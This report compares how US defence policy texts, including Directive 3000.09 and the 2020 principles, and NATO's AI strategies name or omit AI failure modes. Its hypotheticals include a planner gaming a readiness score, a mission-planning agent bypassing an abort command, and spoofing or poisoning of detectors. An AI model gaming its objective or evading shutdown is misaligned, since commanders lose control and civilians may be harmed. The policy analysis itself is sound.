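# Which failure modes military AI strategies and declarations name, and which they omit

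## Failure modes, the documents, and how to tell whether a risk is named

Armed forces use artificial intelligence (AI) to pick out objects in drone footage, sort intelligence reports, plan supply and maintenance, steer vehicles and, in some weapons, select and engage targets once an operator has switched the weapon on. Governments have published policy on such systems since at least 2012, when the US Department of Defense issued its first directive on autonomy in weapons. NATO, national defence ministries, the UN General Assembly and a series of international summits have since added their own texts. Most of these documents promise responsible use, and most mention something that could go wrong, but they differ in which risks they mention. One text may warn of operators who trust a machine too much, while another requires an off switch without explaining what kind of failure would call for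 its use.

Such choices of wording are among the few public signs of a government's threat model, its working picture of what can go wrong, who or what causes it, and what deserves protection. They are imperfect signs because officials don't publish everything they know. Comparing them requires a fixed list of failures to look for and a rule for deciding when a text mentions one.

### The kinds of text and whom they bind

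A strategy sets out what a ministry wants from AI and where it will put money and effort. It guides the ministry's staff but rarely contains binding duties. The ministry also writes it with allies, rivals, legislators and suppliers in mind.

A directive is an order within one department. The U.S. Department of Defense's *Autonomy in Weapon Systems* (2023), better known by its number, 3000.09, applies to the whole department and covers the design, testing and use of autonomous and semi-autonomous weapons. Programme managers, testers and military lawyers have to work from it. It does not cover cyber capabilities, unarmed platforms or mines, and the deputy secretary of defense can waive the senior review of new weapons for urgent military need.

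Principles are short lists of general commitments that an institution makes about its own conduct. They can become requirements over time. The five US principles began as a memorandum from the secretary of defense in February 2020. The 2023 directive repeats them almost word for word and requires AI in weapons to be consistent with them.

States that endorse a political declaration make a political commitment, not a legal one. In the US-led *Political Declaration on Responsible Military Use of AI and Autonomy* (2023), reproduced in Georgetown University's AGORA database, endorsing states pledge that they "will" implement its measures, but each measure is worded as something states "should" do. The texts of the Responsible AI in the Military Domain (REAIM) summits work in a similar way. A UN General Assembly resolution addresses every member state, including those that voted against it, but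 its recommendations are not binding. Diplomats are the main readers of both kinds of document.

Advisory reports are not binding, but they often explain points that the official text covers only briefly. The Defense Innovation Board, a committee that advises the Pentagon's leaders, states in *AI Principles* (2019) that it does not speak for the Department of Defense.

The meaning of an omission therefore depends on the type of document. If a directive omits a failure mode, testers may have no instruction to look for it. A declaration may omit one because a single delegation objected or because the drafters wanted to keep the text to a page or two.

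### The failure modes

A failure mode is a distinct way an AI system, or the people using it, can cause unintended harm. Eight failure modes recur in writing on military AI.

*Automation bias* is the tendency of people to accept a machine's output without judging it for themselves. For example, a watch officer might confirm a missile warning because the console displays one, even though a second radar shows an empty sky. The software has also made an error, but it causes harm only because the officer accepts it.

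*Unintended bias* is systematic error in a system's outputs that its makers did not want, usually caused by its data or design. A recognition system trained on footage of one region might mark men carrying farm tools in another region as armed. The word "unintended" matters because the Defense Innovation Board wanted some bias. The supporting volume to its *AI Principles* argues that every system has some bias, because somebody chose its data and its measures of success, and that military systems should be "appropriately biased" towards hitting enemy combatants and sparing civilians. Its definition of algorithmic bias also includes misinterpretation and "off-label" use, meaning use for a purpose the makers did not plan, so the fault can start with the user as well as the data.

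*Adversarial manipulation* is deliberate deception of an AI system by an opponent. It includes spoofing, where the opponent feeds the system false inputs, and poisoning, where the opponent corrupts the data from which it learns. For example, an opponent might paint a pattern on a truck's roof that makes a detector report a bus. Adversarial manipulation is on the list because the people operating the system do not intend the result, even though the opponent does.

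*Brittleness* is a sharp loss of performance when conditions differ from those a system was trained or tested on. A vehicle detector that works over desert in summer may fail over snow, even without enemy interference. In its main 2019 report, the Defense Innovation Board called practical applications of AI "often brittle".

The documents use *unintended behaviour* as a general phrase for a system doing something its designers or operators did not want. The phrase covers a supply drone leaving its assigned route, for example, without specifying why the drone left.

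*Goal misspecification* is a narrower term. It means that a system competently pursues the objective it was given or learned, but that objective differs from what people wanted. For example, if an army asks a planning system to maximise the share of vehicles that units report as ready, the system might postpone the inspections that find faults. The score would rise without anything malfunctioning. Making the planner more capable does not fix this kind of failure and may worsen it, because a more capable planner will find more ways to raise the score.

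*Loss of control* means that people can no longer direct, correct or stop a system. Writers use the phrase for two different situations. In the first, operators cannot keep up or cannot intervene. For example, an air-defence battery fires on a salvo faster than its crew can check the tracks, or jamming cuts the link to a drone boat. The system would still follow an order that arrived in time. In the second, the system acts on aims of its own. A mission-planning agent that has learned to value completing its mission might bypass an abort command because aborting would prevent completion. Faster communications and slower rules of engagement help with the battery, but they do little for the agent because it already receives the order. Policy texts often don't specify which situation they mean.

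Goal misspecification can lead to this second kind of loss of control, but the two are separate failures. For example, the planner that postpones inspections may still stop as soon as an officer tells it to.

*Escalation* here means that AI's speed, errors or advice make a crisis or war larger or more violent. For example, two navies' automated patrol craft might respond to each other's manoeuvres by raising their alert levels before either headquarters has looked at the situation. The Defense Innovation Board warned of a similar risk, that "AI on AI" interactions could resemble a flash crash, the sudden collapse that trading programs can cause in a stock market.

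Strategies also contain many warnings about arms races, misuse of AI by terrorists or hostile states, slow adoption at home, and dependence on a few commercial vendors. These are strategic risks, which can arise even when every system works exactly as its owner wishes. When Mark Esper, then secretary of defense, announced the 2020 principles, he said that the United States and its allies "must accelerate the adoption of AI" to prevail on future battlefields. The danger he implied was falling behind, and a text can contain many such warnings without any mention of how the technology fails. Escalation is a borderline case. It counts as a failure mode only where the text connects it to what AI systems do or advise, so a general remark about tension between great powers does not qualify.

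### Named, implied, absent

For most purposes, a failure mode can be graded as *named* if the text states it, *implied* if the text only prescribes a remedy that would address it, and *absent* if the text does neither.

A document can name a risk without using the technical term, so "over-reliance on machine recommendations" counts as naming automation bias. A document that uses only general words such as "risks", "failures" or "unintended consequences" is graded as naming unintended behaviour at most, and none of its causes. Preambles and glossaries count, because governments often describe a danger there and put only the duty in the body of the text. Speeches, press remarks and advisers' reports do not count, even when they come from officials.

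The hardest rule to apply is that a remedy implies a failure only if it addresses that failure in particular. A duty to define a system's uses and test it within them implies brittleness, for example, but a general duty to test doesn't imply any particular failure. Without this rule, a text that called for "rigorous testing" or "responsible use" would omit almost nothing, because these make almost any failure less likely.

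*Mapping U.S. Federal AI Governance Against Sector Vulnerability* (Hung, Chowdhury and colleagues, 2026) uses a different standard. It scores 684 US federal documents on 24 kinds of AI risk as no mention, a brief mention, or "good" coverage with specific measures. A document earns credit only if it addresses the risk itself, so a text that describes oversight bodies gets none for "governance failure" unless it explains how those bodies might fail. Under that rule, many of the failures this report grades as implied would fall into the bottom category. This report grades them separately because a government that orders an off switch has plainly thought of some reason to use one. It also grades a risk as "named" even if a document mentions it only in a passing clause, whereas the paper's top score depends on how fully the document deals with the risk.

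### A worked example: the "Governable" principle

The U.S. Department of Defense's February 2020 press release, *DOD Adopts Ethical Principles for Artificial Intelligence*, lists five principles for both combat and non-combat uses. "Responsible" means that personnel should exercise judgement and care and remain responsible for AI capabilities. Under "Equitable", the department will take deliberate steps to minimise unintended bias. "Traceable" means that relevant personnel must understand the technology and that its methods and data must be auditable. Under "Reliable", systems should have well-defined uses and be tested within those uses throughout their lives.

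"Governable" is the principle that comes closest to addressing loss of control over machines. The department undertakes to build AI capabilities that fulfil their intended functions and can "detect and avoid unintended consequences". It also wants to be able to "disengage or deactivate deployed systems that demonstrate unintended behavior". The Arms Control Association's *Pentagon Invests in AI, Issues Principles* describes this as the only one of the five principles that addresses unintended and possibly lethal action by autonomous systems.

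The principle names unintended behaviour, but this is a symptom with many possible causes. If a patrol boat turns towards a friendly vessel, an enemy may have spoofed its navigation signal, its vision system may have failed in fog because it was trained only on images from clear weather, or its designers may have rewarded it for closing distance to unidentified ships without considering friendly ones. The principle prescribes switching the boat off in all three cases. That is sensible in the moment, but it doesn't help an engineer decide what to look for beforehand, and the three causes call for quite different tests.

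The Pentagon's "governable" principle implies loss of control but does not name it. It requires that people keep the ability to stop a system, which makes sense only if they might lose it. According to PBS's *Pentagon adopts new ethical principles for using AI in war*, Lieutenant General Jack Shanahan, who ran the Pentagon's Joint Artificial Intelligence Center, explained "governable" in much the same terms, saying there has to be a way to disengage or deactivate the system. Both the principle and his explanation describe the remedy, and neither specifies whether the failure is operators reacting too slowly or the system resisting them.

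Goal misspecification is absent. A system with the wrong goal arguably fails the duty to build systems that "fulfill their intended functions", but that phrase describes the aim of all engineering and adds no step that would expose a gap between the coded objective and what the commander intended. Deactivation doesn't solve this either, because someone must first recognise the behaviour as unintended, and the planner's excellent readiness figures give nobody a reason to look. A short clause would have changed the grade, such as a warning that systems may meet an assigned objective in ways commanders did not want.

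The same procedure, run across all five principles, gives the following result.

| Failure mode | Grade | Words that decide it |
|---|---|---|
| Automation bias | Implied | "appropriate levels of judgment and care" |
| Unintended bias | Named | "minimize unintended bias" |
| Adversarial manipulation | Implied | "security" as an object of testing |
| Brittleness | Implied | "explicit, well-defined uses", with testing inside them |
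| Unintended behaviour | Named | "unintended behavior" |
| Loss of control | Implied | "disengage or deactivate" |
| Goal misspecification | Absent | none |
| Escalation | Absent | none |

The grade for adversarial manipulation is the most doubtful of these. "Security" could mean little more than passwords and locked server rooms, so a stricter reader would mark adversarial manipulation as absent.

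A few months earlier, in October 2019, the department's advisers on the Defense Innovation Board had recommended wording that named escalation, referring to systems that show "unintended escalatory or other behavior". Klare (2019), in *Pentagon Board Issues AI Guidelines*, reported that arms control advocates cared most about this principle because it bears on whether commanders can prevent unintended escalation in a crisis, possibly a nuclear one. Some board members thought even the draft left too much to chance, and the board added that the disengagement could be "human or automated". The department's version dropped both that phrase and the reference to escalation. It also replaced "robustness" with "effectiveness" in the "Reliable" principle, which removed the word closest to brittleness.

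The board's commentary went further and listed "mis-specifying a goal or value-function" among the things that can go wrong with systems whose outputs nobody can check against a known truth. It also counted a system's ability to modify itself among the sources of failure. In a footnote, the board considered whether the department should require that every AI system can be disabled completely. It hesitated because the armed forces already use weapons that nobody can call back after a certain point, and a stricter standard for AI might constrain them. The same footnote includes the view that concerns about AI systems "learning and evolving to disobey commands are not unreasonable". The board also warned that interrupting a system that keeps learning, without distorting what it learns, "is no easy task".

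A failure mode can be absent from a text even when the people behind the text knew about it. The department had escalation and wrong goals in writing from its own advisers before it adopted the principles, and their absence from the final wording does not show that it decided they did not matter. Air Force Times' *The Pentagon now has 5 principles for artificial intelligence* reports that Shanahan attributed most of the differences between the two versions to lawyers.

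### How AGORA tags documents

AGORA, which Georgetown's Emerging Technology Observatory built with researchers at Purdue University, is the largest systematic attempt to record what AI policies address. Arnold, Schiff and colleagues described its 77 codes in *Introducing the AI Governance and Regulatory Archive (AGORA)*. The codes fall into five groups: risk factors, harms, governance strategies, incentives for compliance, and fields of application. Risk factors, adapted from categories in the US National Institute of Standards and Technology's AI Risk Management Framework, are properties that make a system prone to cause harm, such as bias or insecurity. Harms include injury and financial loss. The "Bias" code applies where a document "governs undesirable biases in the outputs of AI systems", and annotators get a sample passage and keywords for it.

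An AGORA annotator reads each document in full, usually after a screener has divided it into segments, and decides which codes apply. A second person reviews the work, and the two resolve any disagreements. According to the Emerging Technology Observatory's *Documentation*, annotators consider only operative text, meaning text with practical effect, and tag what it "explicitly states or clearly and directly implies". An AGORA tag therefore combines two of the grades above, so a text that warns of a failure can get the same tag as one that only requires a remedy for it. A danger mentioned only in an explanatory preamble gets no tag.

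Arnold and colleagues had two separate pairs of trained readers, each an annotator and a reviewer, code the same 21 documents. The pairs scored 0.83 overall on Gwet's AC1, a measure of agreement that corrects for chance and reaches 1 when coders always agree. Scores for individual codes ranged from 0.43 to 1, so agreement was good on average but poor on some concepts. The average was high partly because many cases were easy. The median document carried 8 of the 77 codes, so most decisions were that a code did not apply.

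Two military texts show the difficulty. AGORA's record of *DoDD 3000.09 ("Autonomy in weapon systems")* has seven risk-factor tags, which a second editor has not yet reviewed. Its record of the 2023 political declaration has eight governance-strategy tags and no risk-factor tags, although the declaration asks states to minimise "unintended bias" and to mitigate "the risk of automation bias". The first phrase seems clearly to warrant a tag under the database's own definition of bias. A researcher who counted tags without reading the declaration would conclude that it names no risks.

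Language models have made such counting much easier, but they also make errors. Researchers at MIT had a model rate about 1,000 AGORA documents and found that it marked texts as covering a risk when they only contained governance language. In MIT's *AI Governance Map*, they set aside the result for "governance failure" because the model had not interpreted the category well enough. This is another case of the remedy problem, since the model can mistake a paragraph about oversight for one about what happens when oversight fails.

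Whether a risk counts as named can even depend on how much of a document annotators consider at once. AGORA's annotators tag each segment on its own, without considering cross-references or the definitions of terms it uses. This matters a good deal for the 2023 weapons directive, because the body mostly uses the word "failures" and the glossary lists their causes.

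## The US directive on autonomous weapons, 2012 and 2023

Directive 3000.09, which the U.S. Department of Defense first issued in November 2012, is mostly about failure. A stated aim of both that version and the 2023 one is to "minimize the probability and consequences of failures" that could lead to "unintended engagements". Both cover autonomous weapons, which can select and engage targets without further intervention once activated, and semi-autonomous weapons, which engage only individual targets or specific groups of targets that an operator has selected.

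The glossary defines failure broadly, as a loss of intended function or an inability "to perform as intended or designed". The harm that can follow is an unintended engagement, which the 2023 wording defines as the use of force against people or objects that commanders or operators did not intend to target, including collateral damage beyond what the law of war, the rules of engagement and the commander's intent allow. The 2012 wording counted only force "resulting in damage", so it did not cover a missile that narrowly missed a friendly aircraft. Neither version of this definition covers a weapon that does not fire and lets an incoming missile through.

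The department was not trying to discourage such weapons. The Federation of American Scientists noted that a few months earlier the Defense Science Board, a Pentagon advisory committee, had urged the department to "more aggressively use autonomy in military missions". Even so, Human Rights Watch (2013), a critic of fully autonomous weapons, credited the directive with acknowledging that they could fail and endanger civilians.

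### Twelve causes of failure

The 2012 glossary lists twelve causes of failure and leaves the list open with the words "including, but not limited to".

Two of the causes involve the operator. "Human error" would cover a soldier who enters the wrong coordinates, and "human-machine interaction failures" would cover a display that leaves a crew unsure whether their launcher is in automatic mode. Automation bias could fall under either heading but is not named in either. Malfunctions, communications degradation and software coding errors are ordinary technical faults.

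Six of the twelve causes are things an enemy might do: cyber attacks, infiltration into the industrial supply chain, jamming, spoofing, decoys, and "other enemy countermeasures or actions". Infiltration would cover a chip that an opponent altered before delivery. It could also cover poisoned training data, although neither version of the directive mentions training data. The twelfth cause, "unanticipated situations on the battlefield", plainly describes brittleness.

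All twelve causes could affect a missile with no machine learning in it. That is unsurprising for a text from 2012, when the deep learning boom was only beginning, but more surprisingly, the list barely changed in 2023. The U.S. Department of Defense kept every cause in the same order and reworded only one, changing "human-machine interaction failures" to "faulty human-machine interaction". Human Rights Watch (2023) also noted the repetition. The 2023 list still omits skewed data and badly chosen objectives, although other parts of the text deal with AI. No particular accident seems to have prompted the revision. In the Department of Defense's *DoD Announces Update to DoD Directive 3000.09, 'Autonomy In Weapon Systems'*, officials cited changes in the department and the world, and the rule that directives need periodic renewal.

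The main change to the definition is a new sentence after the list. Minimising failure now means reducing unintended engagements "to acceptable levels while meeting mission objectives", rather than reaching the lowest possible risk by never firing. Scharre (2023), who led the group that drafted the old text, annotated the new one in *NOTEWORTHY* and took this sentence to mean that the department does not expect zero failures. Scharre also pointed out that testing and training once had to "ensure" that weapons work as anticipated and now have to "provide sufficient confidence", a softer requirement.

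Both changes are arguably more honest, since testing cannot guarantee how a weapon will behave in combat. But the directive gives no figure for acceptable risk. It leaves the under secretary for research and engineering to set "minimum thresholds of risk and reliability", so outsiders cannot tell how many unintended engagements the department would tolerate.

### What the 2023 text requires

The directive does not pair causes with remedies, but most of the causes have a fairly clear counterpart among its requirements.

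| Cause of failure | Closest requirement in the 2023 text |
|---|---|
| Human error | Certified operator training, including training on the system's limitations |
| Faulty human-machine interaction | Interfaces that trained operators can readily understand, showing which actions are theirs and which are the system's |
| Malfunctions | Safety engineering, and clear procedures for deactivating functions |
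| Communications degradation | None specific to lost links |
| Software coding errors | Software verification, and retesting after changes |
| Cyber attacks | Repeated cyber testing |
| Supply-chain infiltration | Anti-tamper mechanisms and cybersecurity |
| Jamming, spoofing, decoys | AI that is resilient "against adversarial attacks and spoofing" |
| Other enemy countermeasures | Realistic tests against "adaptive adversaries" |
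| Unanticipated situations | Limits of time and area, and monitoring after fielding |

The word "adaptive" makes the testing requirement more demanding, because a weapon that ignores the decoys its testers built may still be deceived by decoys an enemy designs after observing it.

Unlike the other requirements, the limits on time and area contain a failure instead of preventing it. A weapon must complete its engagements within a period and a geographic area "consistent with commander and operator intentions". If it can't, it must terminate the engagement or obtain operator input before continuing. A loitering munition that mistakes buses for missile launchers could therefore hit only the buses inside its assigned area, and only until its time ran out. The 2012 text limited time but not area. Scharre concludes that the department can no longer field an autonomous weapon without limits on both.

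Retesting addresses brittleness and new software faults. After a weapon's initial operational testing, engineers must check that any change has not degraded critical safety features. The service that owns the weapon must also watch for changes in the design or the operating environment that call for more tests. Before the weapon is fielded, testers must show that engineers can reprogram it quickly enough to correct unintended behaviour. The directive does not set up a central record of what goes wrong. *U.S. Senate Panel Approves AI, Autonomous Weapons Rules* (Liang, 2026) reports that a defence bill the Senate Armed Services Committee approved in June 2026 would create one, covering failures, unintended behaviour and near misses. Much of the testing the directive requires depends on the Pentagon's operational testing office, which the Pentagon's budget request would cut by two-thirds, according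 to the same article.

Communications degradation is the weakest entry in the table. Under the 2012 directive, if a semi-autonomous weapon on an uncrewed platform lost its communications link, it must not select and engage targets that an authorised operator had not already chosen. The 2023 text omits this rule. The drafters may have thought it redundant, because a weapon that can choose new targets in any of its modes now counts as autonomous and normally needs senior review. The general duty to stop or ask for operator input still applies, although a weapon that has lost its link cannot request input. But designers must now work out for themselves what a weapon should do when its link fails, which the old rule specified.

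The 2023 text also removes wording about loss of control. The 2012 text refers eleven times to "loss of control of the system", adding "to unauthorized parties" in three of those places. The 2023 text mostly refers instead to unauthorised parties "interfering with the operation of the system". The 2012 wording was probably meant to cover hijacking, and "interfering" also covers an enemy who disrupts a weapon without taking it over. But without "to unauthorized parties", the 2012 phrase could also describe a weapon that its own crew cannot stop. The 2023 text never states that danger and only prescribes remedies, such as deactivation procedures and, for supervised weapons, the ability to end an engagement before the damage becomes unacceptable.

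Officials sometimes describe the directive as stricter than it is. In NOTUS's *The U.S. Military's AI Policy Is Up For Debate*, a defence official claims that under the directive a human operator "has always been in the loop", but the directive contains no such rule. It requires designs to allow "appropriate levels of human judgment over the use of force". According to Just Security's *The Pentagon's Autonomous Weapons Definitions Don't Need an Overhaul* (2026), US diplomats said in 2016 that this standard was deliberately vague because the right level depends on the setting.

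### Senior review

Three senior officials must approve an autonomous weapon before formal development, and three must do so again before fielding. The under secretary for policy and the vice chairman of the Joint Chiefs of Staff take part in both reviews, joined by the under secretary for research and engineering at the first and the under secretary for acquisition at the second. The officials verify most of the requirements above. A substantial change to the weapon's algorithms, mission, environment, targets or expected countermeasures can trigger a new review.

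Semi-autonomous weapons are exempt from the process, as are some supervised weapons that defend bases, ships and vehicles by firing at equipment and not at people. Scharre notes that the 2012 text required these supervised weapons to be in the same place as military personnel, who could shut them down by hand if they malfunctioned. The 2023 text exempts them even when nobody is nearby. It also lets any one of the three responsible officials request a waiver for urgent military need, whereas the 2012 text listed all three.

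Whether a weapon counts as semi-autonomous can therefore decide whether senior officials review it. The 2023 glossary clarifies that a "specific target group" means something like a particular formation of tanks, not a type of tank. Just Security describes a case this does not settle. A brigade launches a drone swarm at a tank formation that scouts spotted 20 minutes earlier, and the tanks scatter before the swarm arrives. If the drones then search the area for individual tanks, it is unclear whether they are still attacking the group the operator selected.

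It is also unclear how often the review happens. A Pentagon spokesperson told DefenseScoop that the department could not comment on the process for any particular weapon (*After 3000.09 update, DOD stays quiet on lethal autonomous weapon reviews*, 2023).

### Whether "intentions" covers a wrong objective

The directive's list of causes does not include goal misspecification. The nearest entry is software coding errors, but a system can pursue the wrong objective even if its code has no errors. The directive's repeated references to what commanders and operators intend might still cover misspecified goals.

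There is a reasonable case that they do. Under the glossary, whether an engagement is unintended depends on what people wanted, not on the specification, so a weapon that works exactly as designed but strikes the wrong building has still caused an unintended engagement. The 2023 text also added a requirement that officials verify, in the first senior review, that the weapon's design and planned use, including its "target selection and engagement logic", account for risks to non-targets in line with commanders' and operators' intent. This check could expose a targeting rule that covers more than the commander intended. Testers must also analyse "unanticipated emergent behavior". The 2012 text attributed such behaviour to complex environments, but the 2023 text dropped that explanation, so the phrase can also cover behaviour with causes inside the system.

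The case against starts with the sentence containing the phrase, where "intentions" governs when and where an engagement takes place and under what other constraints. A weapon can respect all of these while pursuing a poor objective. Suppose a commander sends a swarm to suppress air defences in a valley for two hours so that helicopters can pass, but its designers scored it on the number of radars destroyed. The swarm might spend its munitions on a dozen small, easy radars and leave the one battery that threatens the helicopters. Every target would be a legitimate enemy radar, struck inside the valley and within the two hours, so there would be no unintended engagement even though the helicopters would still be in danger.

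The duty to stop or ask for help wouldn't catch this mistake either, because the swarm is doing well by its own measure. Testing might also miss it, because the directive has testers confirm that AI is robust "according to design requirements", and the mistake may be in those requirements.

On balance, the 2023 text implies goal misspecification, but only where a wrong objective endangers people or things nobody meant to attack. A stricter reader would grade this failure mode as absent. The 2012 text lacks the check on targeting logic and does not imply goal misspecification.

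| Failure mode | 2012 | 2023 | Words that decide it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Automation bias | Implied | Implied | training on the "limitations of the system's autonomy" |
| Unintended bias | Absent | Named | "minimize unintended bias", from the 2020 principles |
| Adversarial manipulation | Named | Named | "spoofing, decoys" |
| Brittleness | Named | Named | "unanticipated situations on the battlefield" |
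| Unintended behaviour | Named | Named | "unanticipated emergent behavior" |
| Loss of control | Named | Implied | "loss of control of the system" in 2012; "deactivate" in 2023 |
| Goal misspecification | Absent | Implied | "target selection and engagement logic" |
| Escalation | Absent | Absent | none |

### Outside the directive's scope

These grades apply only to weapons. The directive excludes cyber capabilities, unarmed platforms, mines, unguided and manually guided munitions, and unexploded ordnance. The 2023 version added an explicit exclusion for autonomous systems "that are not weapon systems".

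That last exclusion leaves out most decision-support software, meaning programs that sort intelligence, suggest targets or propose plans. The directive's rules on testing, training and interfaces apply when a weapon's own software points out possible targets to its operator, but they don't apply to a program at headquarters that does the same task for an officer, who then passes the coordinates to a pilot.

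Suppose the program wrongly marks a family's house as a command post, and the officer accepts the suggestion without checking it. The pilot's bomb then works as designed and hits the house. It is debatable whether this is an unintended engagement, because the officer intended to hit that house. The directive doesn't cover the officer's automation bias or any bias in the data behind the suggestion. It also doesn't cover a planning tool whose advice leads a commander to escalate a crisis.

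This gap has become more important as armed forces have adopted such tools. In the war in Iran, according to Just Security, AI has automated or advised on steps before and after weapons are aimed and fired. Just Security also finds it unclear where AI agents that propose courses of action would fall under the directive. In June 2026 the White House's *National Security Presidential Memorandum/NSPM-11* (2026) ordered an update to the directive within 90 days. A week later Senator Gallego (2026) asked the defense secretary how the new version would prevent friendly fire, including incidents resulting from "targeting recommendations produced by AI-enabled decision support systems". The 2023 text does not cover such recommendations when they come from software outside the weapon.

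## NATO's principles of responsible use and its 2024 strategy

NATO's principles cover the decision-support software that Directive 3000.09 leaves out. In October 2021 the alliance's defence ministers endorsed its first AI strategy, which contains six Principles of Responsible Use. The principles apply "across all types of AI applications", so they cover both missiles and programs that summarise intelligence reports. But they are much less detailed than the directive. NATO describes them as a baseline for its members and says they do not supersede any existing national or international obligation.

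The public has only official summaries of the 2021 strategy and of the revision that NATO leaders endorsed in July 2024. Breaking Defense's *NATO updates AI strategy for the age of ChatGPT* (2024) reported on the day the revision appeared that NATO had not released the full document and that the summary included few details. NATO has considered any failure that a summary names, but a failure missing from the summary may still appear in the full text. NATO also has an obvious reason not to publish a list of its systems' weak points. "Absent" is therefore weaker evidence here than for the US directive, which anyone can read in full.

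### What each principle is meant to prevent

The six principles resemble the Pentagon's five of 2020, with a separate principle on lawfulness and some changes of wording.

*Lawfulness* requires Allies to develop and use AI in accordance with national and international law, including humanitarian and human rights law where they apply. It guards against unlawful use, such as a strike that kills civilians out of proportion to its military value. Brittleness, bias or a careless operator could all lead to such a strike, so the principle does not name or imply a specific one of the eight failure modes.

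The principle of *responsibility and accountability* calls for "appropriate levels of judgment and care" and for clear human responsibility. The call for judgment implies a risk of automation bias, because an operator who confirms whatever the screen shows is not exercising judgment. The call for clear responsibility implies a risk of an accountability gap, in which an operation goes wrong and the commander, the operator and the supplier can each blame another.

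The *explainability and traceability* principle implicitly addresses opacity, where nobody can tell why a system produced an output. The Pentagon's version requires personnel to understand the technology, while NATO's requires the applications to be "appropriately understandable and transparent". NATO's requirement helps operators who want to check an output, but it does little to get other operators to check.

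The *reliability* principle refers to brittleness only indirectly. It requires applications to have well-defined use cases and Allies to test the applications' "safety, security, and robustness" within those cases. "Robustness" is slightly closer to naming the failure than the Pentagon's "effectiveness", but it still names only the quality that a brittle system lacks.

NATO's *governability* principle names unintended behaviour, but does not specify what might cause it. It also implies loss of control, and its wording is nearly the same as that of the Pentagon's principle. It includes "appropriate human-machine interaction", which would cover a console that shows so many routine messages that its warnings are hard to see.

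NATO's *Bias mitigation* principle names a failure mode in its title and covers unintended bias in development, use and data sets. That is broad enough to include a detector that misses one country's tanks because it was trained on pictures of another's. But when NATO explains what it will do, it promises to minimise biases "against individual traits, such as gender, ethnicity or personal attributes". This wording fits recruitment tools and face-recognition systems better than tank detectors.

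### Interference by opponents

The 2021 summary describes threats from opponents in more detail than accidents. NATO expects state and non-state actors to "exploit defects or limitations within our AI technologies" and wants to protect its AI from "interference, manipulation, or sabotage". The summary proposes threat analysis frameworks, security audits that put systems under stress, and AI-enabled cyber defence. It also warns that AI could create weak points in critical infrastructure, and that opponents may use disinformation to make Allied publics distrust military AI.

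The corresponding passage on safe use is vaguer. NATO promises best practices, bias mitigation and "appropriate risk and/or impact assessments" before it deploys AI, but bias is the only specific risk the passage names. NATO acknowledges "defects or limitations" in Allied systems, but only as weaknesses an enemy could exploit.

### What the 2024 revision adds

The revision keeps the six principles and responds mainly to generative AI, which produces text, code, images and audio. NATO now distinguishes narrow AI, built for specific tasks, from frontier or foundation models, which can perform many complex ones. It notes that the two carry different risks but does not explain how the risks differ. NATO also considers it "vital" to use the new technologies as soon as possible, where applicable.

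Breaking Defense reported at the time that US defence and intelligence agencies had discouraged staff from using public chatbots for work because of hallucinations (plausible but false output), poisoned data, and developers who collect users' sensitive information. The NATO summary mentions none of these specific risks.

The 2024 strategy lists several other issues that "merit NATO's attention". One is a possible shortage of good public data for training models. Such a shortage can lead to failures, because a model trained on too little good data may be biased or brittle. NATO connects data to bias, when it asks for quality data without "unintended bias", but not to brittleness. Another issue is the energy that large models consume, which is not a failure mode.

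The list also includes accountability in human-machine teams, which is related to automation bias but distinct from it. If an officer approves 200 target suggestions in an hour without examining any of them, it is clear who is accountable, but the officer is still trusting the machine too much. The last item is the "technical and governance issues" that arise when armed forces adopt civilian products. For example, a speech-recognition model trained on podcasts might transcribe radio traffic from a moving vehicle poorly. That would be brittleness, although NATO does not describe the problem that way.

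The summary describes disinformation in more detail than any other harm. It warns of AI-enabled information operations, hostile use of "gendered narratives" and technologically facilitated gender-based violence, which would include fake sexual images of a politician or a soldier. NATO fears that such campaigns could affect elections, divide the alliance, demoralise societies and armed forces in a conflict, and lower trust in institutions. Breaking Defense judged this passage more detailed and more dire than its 2021 counterpart. These serious dangers are strategic risks rather than failure modes.

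The passage also appears under a heading that begins "Minimising adversarial interference", but none of the three paragraphs under that heading deals with tampering with Allied AI. One describes the safety concerns about emerging AI as "significant" without specifying them, one covers disinformation, and one recommends foresight and scenario planning. The newer summary has no equivalent to the 2021 material on manipulation and sabotage, though the full strategy may well retain that material.

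### Where the weight falls

The grades for 2024 below cover only the revision's own wording. The 2021 principles remain in force alongside it.

| Failure mode | 2021 | 2024 | Words that decide it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Automation bias | Implied | Absent | "appropriate levels of judgment and care" in 2021 |
| Unintended bias | Named | Named | "unintended bias" in both |
| Adversarial manipulation | Named | Named | "interference, manipulation, or sabotage" in 2021; "adversarial interference" in a 2024 heading |
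| Brittleness | Implied | Implied | "robustness" in 2021; testing under varied "operational conditions" in 2024 |
| Unintended behaviour | Named | Implied | "unintended behaviour" in 2021; testing whether AI "can be used safely" in 2024 |
| Loss of control | Implied | Absent | "disengagement or deactivation" in 2021 |
| Goal misspecification | Absent | Absent | none |
| Escalation | Absent | Absent | none |

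On this evidence, NATO pays more attention to how opponents might use AI or interfere with Allied AI than to how its own systems might fail without interference. Where it deals with its own systems, it mostly lists qualities they should have. Slides by an adviser at NATO headquarters, *Responsible AI and data exploitation at NATO* (Nguyen, 2024), show a similar balance. They list six main challenges. Three are hostile use, a more complicated cyber threat and further corrosion of the information space, and a fourth is that technology is outpacing rules and organisations. Only two, poor data and AI being "still a black box", concern the systems themselves.

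Nguyen objected to the black box because it affects the trust of decision-makers, users and publics. Nguyen seems to worry that people will trust AI too little, not too much. This emphasis makes sense if the principles are partly meant to win people over. *NATO and Emerging Technologies* (2026) argues that NATO has struggled for credibility with the private sector, and that it talks about responsible use to persuade firms that it is ethical and trustworthy.

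Goal misspecification is absent for much the same reason as in the Pentagon's principles. A program that ranks intelligence reports by how often analysts open them could learn to put alarming reports first, yet still be lawful, well tested within its use case and free of ethnic bias. Explainability offers the best chance of catching the mistake, because analysts who saw what drives the ranking might object to it. But explainability can help with many faults, and NATO does not connect it with wrong objectives.

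The 2021 summary uses the word "escalate" only to say that AI will "escalate the speed of the threats we face". This refers to how fast opponents act, not to AI making a crisis worse, which outside analysts treat as a danger. Kunertova (2026), in *How NATO can integrate AI to prevail in future algorithmic warfare*, concludes that military AI brings no new kinds of vulnerability but leaves more room for human error and miscalculation.

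Oktenli (2026), in *The Alliance Has No Common Answer To A Machine-Speed Question*, describes a form of escalation peculiar to alliances. Suppose three Allies share a network of autonomous systems. One requires a person to authorise each engagement, another allows autonomous engagement inside an approved area, and the third treats autonomous engagement as routine self-defence. If the network acts under the most permissive rule, the more cautious members may find they took part in a strike their own rules forbid. Responsibility could lie with the state whose platform fired, the state whose sensors found the target, or the commander who set up the network. Oktenli argues that NATO's principles cannot settle this, because they require accountability without specifying whose rules prevail.

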